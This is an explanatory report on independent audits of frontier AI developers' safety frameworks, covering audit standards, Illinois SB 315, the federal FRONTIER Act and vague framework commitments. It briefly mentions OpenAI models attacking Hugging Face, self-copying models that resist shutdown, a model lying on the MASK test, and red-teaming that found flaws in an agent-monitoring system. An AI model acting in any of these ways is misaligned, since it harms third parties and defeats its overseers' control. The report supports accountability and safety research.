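# Third-party audits of AI developers' safety frameworks by auditors without frontier AI expertise

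## What a safety framework is and what it means to audit one

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will keep its most capable AI models from causing severe harm. These frameworks are published by frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each developer writes its own, naming the dangers it will test for, the point at which it will act and the action it will take. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risk (mass casualties or very large damage), for example from biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

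Outsiders have little means of knowing whether a developer follows its safety framework. An audit by an independent firm is one way to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such an audit. But accounting firms, which have the longest record in auditing, have little or no experience with frontier AI.

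### From threat to release decision

Most frameworks follow the same chain of reasoning, from a threat to a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and finally a decision about release.

The threat is a path by which a model could lead to severe harm, such as a person with basic training using its advice to make a known pathogen. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections or halt. METR quotes OpenAI as setting its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The developer then tests how close a model has come to the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench,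 an open set of biology questions. A test is only useful if it draws out everything the model can do, and seven of the twelve frameworks commit developers to doing this.

Safeguards come in two main kinds. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model, by training it to refuse, monitoring its use, or restricting who has access. The release decision then follows a rule. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the company could release a model if its abilities fell well short of the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold but the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, at which safeguards must be in place during development whether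 or not the company plans a release. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

Each step depends on the one before it. If the developer picks a test that misses the dangerous ability, it will conclude that the model is below the threshold and release it without extra safeguards, and its paperwork will still be in order.

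METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first policy into effect on September 19 of that year. The UK government encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the summit it hosted that November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Only three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies, according to METR's 2024 edition of *Common Elements*. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company's core pledge was to publish the thresholds at which it regarded a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies have signed since. Companies also revise these documents. Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in July 2026, the fifth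 that year, so an auditor has to establish which version was in force on the day of each decision.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants have a general standard for checking things other than financial accounts, called ISAE 3000 (Revised). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes it, confirmed in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) that the standard stays in use for subjects outside financial and sustainability reporting. Nobody wrote it with AI in mind, but its definitions, as they appear in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), fit the case well. An audit in this sense has five parts:

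- a subject, which here is what the developer did over some period: the tests it ran, the safeguards it applied, the releases it approved;
- criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor measures the subject, which here are the commitments in the framework;
- evidence, of which the auditor needs enough (sufficiency) and of good enough quality (appropriateness);
- an opinion, the auditor's written conclusion;
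- a reader other than the audited company, who relies on that opinion. It may be a customer, a government, a rival developer or the public.

The company may declare that it complied, in which case the auditor checks that declaration, or the auditor may measure compliance directly. Accountants call the confidence that the auditor's opinion gives its reader "assurance", and they offer two levels of it.

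For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion that the developer complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states only whether anything they found suggests that the developer did not comply. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model before release. A limited engagement might consist of questioning the head of testing and reading a few reports. In a reasonable engagement, the auditor would also examine the company's procedure for ensuring that testing comes first, confirm through more than interviews that it exists, and compare the dates of tests and releases for a larger sample of models. Even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because auditors work from samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

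Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance ranges from a level that raises the reader's confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount to one just short of reasonable assurance. The level that counts as meaningful within that range depends partly on how much a wrong conclusion would harm the reader, which argues for reasonable assurance when the subject is mass casualties from AI. Criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one, so an auditor who finds a commitment too vague to test cannot solve the problem by offering a weaker opinion.

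### What an audit is not

A model evaluation tests a model, for example to see whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The auditor of a framework checks whether the developer ran the evaluations it promised, when it promised, and acted on the results. Not everyone separates the two, however. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception and dangerous capabilities, treats evaluations as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance.

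A certifier measures a company against a standard that somebody else wrote and that applies to every applicant. Anthropic, for instance, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. In a framework audit, the developer wrote the criteria itself. It chose what to promise and how to word it, and it can change both. This discretion limits what a favourable opinion can mean.

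A company's own staff can also review compliance. Homewood and colleagues think internal reviewers may understand the company better than outsiders do but cannot be as independent, so they treat internal and external reviews as complements. Apollo Research says internal auditors may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to be the ones who slow the work down.

Not everything an accounting firm does for a client is an audit. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the firm carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports the facts it found, without drawing a conclusion. A developer could commission one and describe it to the public as an outside review. An audit report includes the auditor's opinion, so readers should check whether the report contains one.

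### Following the plan and having a good plan

A compliance audit answers the question of whether the developer did what its framework commits it to do. An adequacy assessment answers a different one: would the framework, if the developer followed it, keep risk acceptably low? Homewood and colleagues separate the two in the same way and confine themselves to compliance. (They write "review" where the check is voluntary, and keep "audit" for more formal exercises, typically ones that test compliance with a law.)

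A company can pass the first and fail the second while keeping all its promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) shows how, because it sets out the company's own plan beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. A model crosses one of its thresholds, for novel chemical and biological weapons, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic then plans to advise policymakers on early detection and to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 package. That package includes access controls, classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, and security measures. For the industry, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing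 the weights. Anthropic expects this would probably require security close to SL4, the fourth level on a scale from the research institute RAND.

If a company adopted that plan, carried it out in full and did nothing more, a compliance auditor would have to give it a clean opinion, because a compliance opinion covers only what the company promised. An assessor who judged it against the industry-wide recommendation would have to fail it if its security could not stop a well-resourced thief. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which may be a good reason for promising less.

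There are already assessments of whether the frameworks themselves are adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%. Another assessor might use a different scoring scheme and get different percentages. Still, on these figures, a developer could comply perfectly with a framework that scores less than 20%.

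### Six questions to settle

Homewood and colleagues break the planning of a compliance audit into six questions and describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each. They consider the minimalist and more ambitious answers feasible for a leading developer commissioning its first review.

| Question | Minimalist answer | More ambitious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | One of the "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte) | A Big Four firm together with an evaluation firm such as METR |
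| What evidence do they see? | High-level documents: organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and reports, and interviews with staff |
| How do they judge compliance? | They grade the commitments as written | They first turn key commitments into specific checks, called controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; selected stakeholders also get a summary report |
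| What happens after a failure? | No development or release has to wait | Certain actions wait until a few key areas comply |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

A control is something the auditor can mark as present or absent. If a developer commits to keeping its safety case (the argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, one control might be that two named employees monitor the safety case, and another that the team reviews its threat model every quarter. The comprehensive tier adds a fuller set of controls, specialists from several fields, and technical evidence such as system logs, evaluation results and the auditor's own tests.

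The answers constrain one another. If the developer hands over only charts and minutes, hiring an evaluation firm adds little, because an accountant can read them just as well. Together, the minimalist answers barely amount to an audit. Homewood and colleagues concede that high-level documents give limited assurance of actual compliance, and if the public learns only that a review took place, it has no auditor's opinion to rely on.

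A more serious audit is expected to have three benefits. Employees who anticipate an audit tend to work more carefully, and sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management. Outside parties, including rival developers, gain a reason to trust the developer. Rivals' trust matters because some frameworks define acceptable risk by reference to what competitors have released. Boards also learn about gaps they might otherwise miss. The evidence comes largely from other industries, so it shows that these effects are plausible at a frontier developer, but not how large they would be.

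The difficulties are at least as concrete:

- Auditors who see sensitive material can leak it or store it badly. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties.
- Reviews take up money and staff time, which weighs most on smaller developers.
- An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a motive to find compliance where there is none. An unjustified finding of noncompliance does damage too, to the company's reputation.
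- Some commitments are too loosely worded to measure.
- Employees may hold back for fear of retaliation, breach of confidentiality or legal liability. Those with a financial stake in a release have a further reason to stay quiet.

Homewood and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem from ordinary auditing practice, such as logging every file the auditor opens or rejecting auditors who also sell consulting to the company. Any large accounting firm would know most of these remedies. Loose wording is harder to fix because the developer would have to write firmer promises.

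### Generalist auditors and specialist evaluators

The choice of auditor affects all six questions. A generalist auditor is an accounting, certification or consulting firm that is skilled in audit method but has no experience of testing frontier models. A specialist evaluator is an organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, whose staff test those models and their safeguards. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms low on AI expertise and high on experience of compliance reviews, and give evaluation firms the opposite ratings. These ratings are the judgement of researchers, including METR staff, rather than the result of a trial in which both kinds of firm examined the same company.

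The difference matters because frameworks contain different kinds of commitments. An accountant can use dated documents to check whether a named executive signed a release decision before launch. An auditor needs to understand models to judge whether a test drew out everything a model could do, or whether a monitoring system would catch a model that misbehaved. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who checked only that the system existed and was running would have missed these vulnerabilities and recorded the control as in place.

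## What laws and voluntary pledges require an auditor to check

An auditor has to find out what requires the audit before deciding what to examine. The requirement may come from a statute, a public pledge, or only the auditor's contract with the developer. Its source determines whether the auditor judges compliance or adequacy, who may do the audit, what the public can read, and what happens after a bad result.

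As of December 2026, one American state has made such an audit compulsory. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires it from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar audit nationwide and, for the largest companies, add an outside judgement of whether the framework is good enough.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
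|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; duty starts January 1, 2028 | Bill before the House | Bill before the House |
| Which developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Question for the auditor | Did the developer comply with section 10 of the Act, which includes following its own framework? | Did the developer comply with its own framework? | Do the framework and the developer's practices keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level? |
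| Who may do it | A firm with "demonstrated competence"; no licence | The same | A body licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The same | The same |
| After a bad result | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and possibly a court injunction | A written response from the developer; an emergency order is possible if catastrophe is imminent |

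### Compulsory plans with voluntary contents

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. No law required the companies that signed the Seoul commitments to write one, follow it or let anyone check it. Several states have since required the largest developers to have a framework, but each developer still decides what goes into it. In both cases, the auditor's criteria are "non-statutory" because the developer, rather than a legislature, wrote the promises being checked.

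From January 1, 2028, SB 315 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, incident response, the use of third parties and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses, and it meets this requirement whether it acts when a model can help a novice make a known pathogen or waits until the model can replace a team of specialists. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But it doesn't set a level of that risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

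Once a large developer publishes its safety framework, its promises are legally binding, and it faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with them. The penalty gives companies a reason to word their commitments loosely, since a precise promise is easier to breach. A developer can also avoid a breach by weakening the promise first, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

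California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) were passed before the Illinois law, and neither requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions, thresholds and structure of both. The two earlier laws each require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, call this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". If a developer is covered only by these two laws, its auditor's mandate therefore comes from their contract, though the developer's framework may also promise outside review, which the auditor can hold the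 developer to.

New York may go further with a bill, printed by the State Senate, that would add a "third party verifier" to the same part of the state's business law. The bill defines this verifier as someone the developer engages to verify its compliance with its own framework. The definition excludes the developer's affiliates but does not require expertise, so any such requirement would have to come from elsewhere in the bill.

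Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the earlier state laws with parts of the European Union's AI Act as rules that require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The law firm considers independent verification the significant new requirement in Illinois. That seems right, although the Illinois auditor still largely checks whether the developer kept promises it chose to make.

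### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit from 2028

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that no other state with a similar law requires these audits.

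#### What the audit covers

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act. That takes in the framework and several other duties. The developer must also:

- review the framework at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
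- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its framework.

An accountant can check the first three largely from dated documents. The last is harder, because an auditor needs some independent idea of how dangerous a model is to decide whether the company misled the public about it. The Illinois General Assembly exempted statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption makes the test easier to pass, but a firm with no knowledge of frontier models would still struggle to judge whether a statement was reasonable.

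The Act does not require an auditor to test whether a developer meets the 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents (section 15) or complies with the whistleblower protections (section 20). The framework must still cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The auditor's mandate also does not cover whether the safety framework is adequate. The closest requirement is a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has given named senior staff the power to carry out the framework. Large accounting firms routinely make such judgements about management.

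#### Who may perform it

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having hired or contracted technical experts on frontier model safety, so a firm can bring in expertise it lacks. The clause does not specify how many experts the firm must have worked with, what they must have done, or whether any must take part in the audit itself. A firm that employed a frontier safety specialist last year and sends only accountants to the developer would arguably satisfy the wording. However, the report must list everyone involved, so an informed reader could notice that no specialist took part.

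No state body licenses auditors or approves them in advance, so the developer is the first to judge a firm's competence, when it chooses one. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to have an audit "as required by" the Act, and could presumably argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not count. It will be unclear how much competence the clause requires until a court decides such a case.

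The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. The legislature did not name a standard or specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It seems to have left the auditor and the developer to decide how confident the conclusion has to be.

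Under the conflict-of-interest rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still selects and pays the auditor. The section does not require the developer to change audit firms after a number of years or prohibit the auditor from selling it other services.

An auditor can also depend on a developer without having a financial interest in it. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack, according to a news story republished as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This was an incident investigation, not a framework audit, but a rule about financial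 interests might not cover free credits because they give an evaluator no stake in the company.

#### What the developer publishes

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also set out the audit method, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. These details help readers judge how far to trust the opinion, since a finding of substantial compliance based on a few interviews means much less than one based on system logs.

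Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

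The Act is less clear about whether officials can see that full version. It entitles them to a redacted report on request. But it exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

Section 10 also sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver its report. The developer must retain an auditor each year, and the 30-day period for publication starts when the report arrives.

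#### After a bad result

An adverse finding has no automatic consequence. The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations and may keep a model on the market while it considers them. But if the report shows that the developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General can use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

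A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. They probably worry more about the published report than about the fine.

### The FRONTIER Act: compliance for many, adequacy for a few

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but measures a company's size by its combined revenue and AI development spending over three years. A company that earned $200 million and spent $2 billion on its models in that time would be exempt from the Illinois audit but subject to the federal one. In a statement published by Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the spending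 test, saying it confines the rules to the few companies building the most powerful models.

#### The compliance audit

Much of the federal wording on compliance audits is the same as in Illinois, including the competence clause, the rules on conflicts of interest and the contents of the report. The scope is narrower because a federal auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its framework, not whether its public statements about risk are true.

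The bill is stronger in other respects. The auditor would have a right to see personnel and systems as well as documents. A developer that redacted its published report would have to send the Commerce Department the full text. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a breach lasting a month could cost the developer $30 million. A court could also order the developer to comply.

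The bill would also narrow what developers can leave out. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, then review them at least once a year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), frameworks would have to conform to these requirements. How much discretion developers kept would depend on the requirements, which nobody has written yet. A requirement to "address" biological risk would change little, but a requirement to act at a stated level of capability would give the auditor a criterion that the developer did not write.

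#### The adequacy assessment

Companies in the top tier would also need a review by an independent verification organization. This is a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Under the bill's definition of that phrase, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose two models carry the same small chance of helping someone cause mass casualties, but one is likely to speed up the discovery of new medicines and the other is a slightly better chatbot. The first could pass even if the second fails. So the assessor has to estimate a model's benefits to society as well as its dangers, which neither accountants nor model testers have much experience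 of doing.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its methods and benchmarks, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's technical qualifications. It would also have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, a broader condition than having no financial interest in one client. The applicant could subcontract some of the work to an organisation with specialised expertise if it named the subcontractor in its plan and remained fully responsible for the result. The bill would thus let a generalist firm lead an assessment with specialists working under it, provided the Under Secretary accepts the arrangement.

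The process after each report has fixed deadlines:

1. The assessor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. The assessor has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

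If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must report again within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

A developer could be fined for failing to reply, but the bill's section on assessments does not itself require it to make the corrections. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations when correction is mandatory. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk, however, must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. No state law on frontier AI links an outside reviewer's finding to such a power.

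The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the assessor had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the assessor's main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

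DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier House discussion draft, from June, that would have had licensed organisations both check compliance with the law and assess adequacy for every large developer. The July bill keeps licensed assessors for the top tier and lets everyone else choose an unlicensed auditor. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for relying on licensed assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That keeps the rules flexible, but it also means that a developer just below the top tier could follow a weak framework without any outsider having to say so.

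#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill, which had three sponsors from each party, to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte still hoped to pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The article's details, such as $100 million a year for a federal centre for AI standards, suggest he may have meant the broader Great American AI Act. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends, and their sponsors have to start again.

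According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but the form of their AI legislation is still unclear. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory frameworks, but expects divided government to make any law's scope and timing uncertain.

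The bill could also remove the only existing audit mandate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The proposal Trahan summarized on November 19 would instead let more protective state laws stand. If section 9(b) passed as introduced, Illinois auditors would probably lose their wider mandate and have only the narrower federal one.

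Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets the state designate a federal law whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act's own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated law then counts as complying in Illinois to the extent that it follows that law.

### California certifies verifiers but requires no audit

California has addressed auditors' qualifications before requiring developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says it sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organizations under the state's Government Operations Agency, with requirements for expertise and credible methods. The agency must certify these organizations by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins.

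A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together the two laws should make it easier for a developer to find an auditor vetted by someone else, but they do not require the developer to look for one.

Under SB 813, a certified body would check something a little different from what a framework audit covers. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined a "covered audit" as either a check on whether an AI system or model complies with state law or an assessment of it against an advanced safety standard. Both examine the system or model, whereas a framework audit examines the company's conduct. Since SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, a check on compliance with state law might cover some of that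 conduct, but the definition's wording fits that reading awkwardly.

Illinois requires an audit and California does not, but only California certifies auditors. A developer could hire a California-certified body for its Illinois audit. Illinois law neither requires nor forbids this, and the certificate would be useful evidence of "demonstrated competence".

### Pledges that leave the auditor undefined

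Voluntary pledges are vaguer still. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, so a company could comply by appointing either a specialist evaluator with access to its systems or an accounting firm that reads board minutes.

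The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, addresses the qualifications of external evaluators. However, these evaluators test models, so a developer can satisfy the Code without anyone auditing whether it follows its own safety framework.

Companies can also bind themselves, as Anthropic and G42 did when they promised outside compliance reviews. In all these cases, the contract with the developer has to set the terms that a statute would otherwise set. An auditor should insist that the contract specify which versions of the framework are under review, the period covered, whether the conclusion concerns compliance or adequacy, and the level of assurance. The contract should also specify who receives the report and whether the auditor may publicly correct the developer if it misdescribes the result. If the auditor has no such right, a developer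 could announce that it had passed an independent audit while the auditor's reservations stayed confidential.

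## Turning a company's own framework into criteria an auditor can test

Developers write safety frameworks partly to explain their approach. As a result, much of the text contains no commitments. An auditor has to pick out the commitments, settle what each one means and decide whether it is firm enough to test. The resulting list becomes the audit criteria.

The auditor also has to choose the right document, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have two. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, considers the newer document much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier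 Governance Framework, which applies parts of its older *Preparedness Framework* to legal requirements in California and the European Union. If the audit contract refers only to "the safety framework", a company can steer the auditor towards whichever document is easier to satisfy.

### What makes criteria suitable

Under ISAE 3000, the general standard for audits of non-financial matters, an auditor must judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work, according to IRBA's *SAAEPS 1* (2018), guidance from South Africa's audit regulator. Established criteria are presumed suitable, but criteria that a company develops for itself are not, according to Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a page on an audit guidance website. The auditor of a safety framework therefore has to justify using each commitment as a criterion.

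The standard has five tests, which ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, sets out in its guidance.

Criteria are relevant if they lead to conclusions that help readers make decisions. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to helping improve cyberdefence policies. An auditor could confirm that it did, but a government deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next release would learn very little from this.

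Completeness means that the criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion. Ciferi calls this the test that criteria most commonly fail, because they can look well defined and still omit something important. OpenAI sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets none for nuclear weapons or for models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and lists both as subjects for further research. An auditor could therefore find that OpenAI had respected every threshold and still know little about either of those dangers.

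Criteria are reliable when similarly qualified auditors using them reach reasonably consistent results. An audit firm can check this in advance by having two colleagues apply the same clause to the same facts. They will probably agree on whether a developer tested a model "at least every six months" but disagree on whether its safeguards were "robust".

Criteria are neutral if they don't bias the auditor's conclusion. A developer benefits from a favourable report, so it has a motive to write promises it can hardly break, such as a promise to "consider" a measure. A developer can still write neutral criteria, because how strict a threshold is doesn't depend on who wrote it.

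Finally, readers must be able to understand the criteria. According to Ciferi, this means the criteria lead to clear conclusions that are not open to significantly different interpretations. Safety frameworks often fail this requirement because they use ordinary words, such as "appropriate", that have no settled meaning in AI safety.

An audit can continue even if one commitment is unsuitable. The auditor can ask the developer to define the commitment's terms, or leave the commitment out and disclose the omission to readers. An auditor working under the Illinois law has less freedom to leave commitments out, because the law requires compliance with the whole framework.

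### Five ways a developer keeps its options open

OpenAI's framework contains examples of five kinds of author discretion. The company published the current version in April 2025 and was still using it in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but the posts on its *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include no new version.

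#### Choosing the threshold

A developer sets the level of harm at which its commitments apply. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the threshold in the Illinois law is more than 50 people or $1 billion. A compliance auditor can check whether OpenAI applied its own definition but has no basis for objecting to the definition.

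Even a precise threshold can be disputed if it is unclear which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9% and argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

#### Leaving words undefined

Some commitments in developers' frameworks are worded too vaguely for an auditor to test as written. OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" before a model at the High threshold is deployed. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

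In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations still applied, then added that it had carried out further ones. An auditor could find out which evaluations took place. But to test the commitment consistently, the auditor would need Google to say how large an increase counts as "material", even though most people would agree that this one does.

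#### Putting off the safeguards

OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" of a high enough standard. As of April 2025, it had not said what that standard would be.

The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls. An auditor could now determine when OpenAI first had evidence about Astra, when it specified the safeguards, and whether development continued in between. However, OpenAI could set the standard after it already knew which model would have to meet it.

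#### Making promises depend on competitors

When OpenAI announced the current framework, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could include releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

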